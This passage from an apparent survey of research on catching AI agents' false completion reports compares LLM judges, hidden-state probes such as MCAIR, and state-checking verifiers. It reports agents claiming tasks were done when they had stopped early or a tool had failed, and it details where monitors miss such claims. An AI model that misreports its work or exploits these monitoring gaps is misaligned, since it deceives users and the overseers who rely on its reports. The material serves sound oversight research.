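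When the same model was given every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of 100 correct runs. It still missed false claims in the final reply. Mohammadi added an invented sentence to some replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge always caught one of the four sentences, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. In a separate trial with a live agent, a rule-based checker flagged 13 of 60 runs, and the step-checking judge missed seven of those. In all seven, the agent had stopped early and sent a reply that sounded as if the issue had been resolved.

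Judges may be better at detecting needless repetition than its consequences. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on web agents' runs that experts had labelled for success, needless repetition and unintended side effects. The judges had F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, of 84–90% on repetition. Those built on ordinary language models scored only 27–34% on side effects. A judge might therefore detect that an agent sent a charge three times but miss that the customer paid twice.

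### Reading the model's internal activity

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, look for signs of a false completion report inside the agent's own model. They call a report unfaithful if it claims that the agent completed the task as required but the record of the run does not support this. An honest report of failure counts as faithful.

At each step, a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers called hidden states. MCAIR takes one such state per step, h₁ to h_T, and combines them:

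z = [h₁ ; weighted average of the last k states before h_T ; h_T]

Later states get more weight. With k = 3, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A probe, a small classifier trained on labelled runs, then calculates the risk that the report is unfaithful as σ(w·z + b), where w and b are learned and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. During a run, the current state replaces h_T.

If the risk exceeds 0.5, the harness interrupts the task. It asks the agent whether its evidence supports its progress, whether a tool failed, and whether it used a substitute source that it should disclose. The harness can interrupt up to three times, with at most two rounds of questions each time. The agent may also get two rounds to revise its final report.

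Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe on 3,210 runs by three small open models. Of these runs, 940 ended in an unfaithful report. The failures came from tasks with missing files or unavailable sources. On test runs, the probe's AUROC was 0.91–0.93, compared with 0.83–0.84 for the best judge. The judges probably did better here than in Advani's study because a missing file is visible in the record.

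The correction step had a large effect on the two models that the researchers tried it with. The table shows the share of runs that ended in an unfaithful report:

| Model | Prompt | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Told not to give up easily | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Told to report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Told not to give up easily | 80.9% | 19.7% |
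| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Told to report limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |

These results do not show how much of the gain comes from the probe, because none of the comparison prompts made every agent review its report. Such a prompt might have helped nearly as much.

The probe may also partly detect tasks that are likely to fail. All the unfaithful reports came from blocked tasks, while the genuine successes came from separate tasks that GPT-5.5 wrote. Removing h₁, which the model computes before calling any tool, lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05. The rest of the signal must come from later steps, but a fairer test would compare false and honest reports on the same blocked tasks.

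Naagarajan and Streif offer some independent support for reading internal activity. Their detector learns only from successful runs and measures how far each step's hidden state is from the usual range. On 660 runs of the original τ-bench, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for a judge that called 99% of runs failures. But in most of the failed runs the agent gave up, which is easier to notice than a confident false report. On failures with no tool error, the detector's AUROC was only 0.62.

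Both methods require access to a model's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models. They are also limited to information the model has processed. After a redelivery, for example, the agent's report matches the record, so MCAIR would probably not flag it.

### Checks that query the state

A judge can get new evidence if it has its own tools. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restored the files, databases and desktop programs that agents had left behind and let judges inspect them. Across 516 runs, which also included web searches, using tools raised the judges' average F1 by 0.13, to 0.72. The judges still had to decide what to inspect and how to interpret it.

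Ordinary code can judge success better than a language model if someone has already written down what to check. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the exact state of each application agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model judge that read the record agreed on 95.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have a model write such a program for each task before any agent attempts it. On customer service tasks, the program compares the database before and after the run, and uses the conversation only for requirements that the database can't show. In one case, a program written without this rule accepted an identity check because the customer had mentioned a date of birth, although the database recorded no check.

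The researchers measured agreement with the benchmark's own grades as

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. On τ²-bench, κ was 0.79, though they had developed the method on the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that they had not used for development, it was 0.47. The programs there accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A company that used them would send a lot of correct work back for review.

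*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison of reading records and running checks. It used 36 command-line tasks, each with five runs, of which some had passed and some had failed. GPT-5.6 Luna had to pick a run that had passed. It succeeded on 24 tasks when it scored the records and on 30 when it ran checks in the restored environment. Running checks can leave several runs tied for first place, and a task counted as a success if any of them had passed, so the true gain may be smaller.

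In this system, one copy of the model lists the task's requirements without seeing the agent's work, so the agent's account can't influence the list. Other copies propose the checks, run them and review the evidence. Ordinary code combines the results and never passes a run based on its record alone. On two tasks, the system accepted failed work because it used the state the agent had left as its standard of correctness. Checking during the run raised the agent's successes from 63 to 73 of 87 tasks, but made runs about ten times slower.

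A verifier that checks only the final state can miss a false report made earlier in the run. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which a tool rejected requests to deliver some audio clips. One agent acknowledged the failure, and the other told the user that it had delivered them. Both later got permission and completed the delivery, so the verifier gave both full marks. To catch the false report, it would have had to compare the agent's claim with the state at the time the agent made it.
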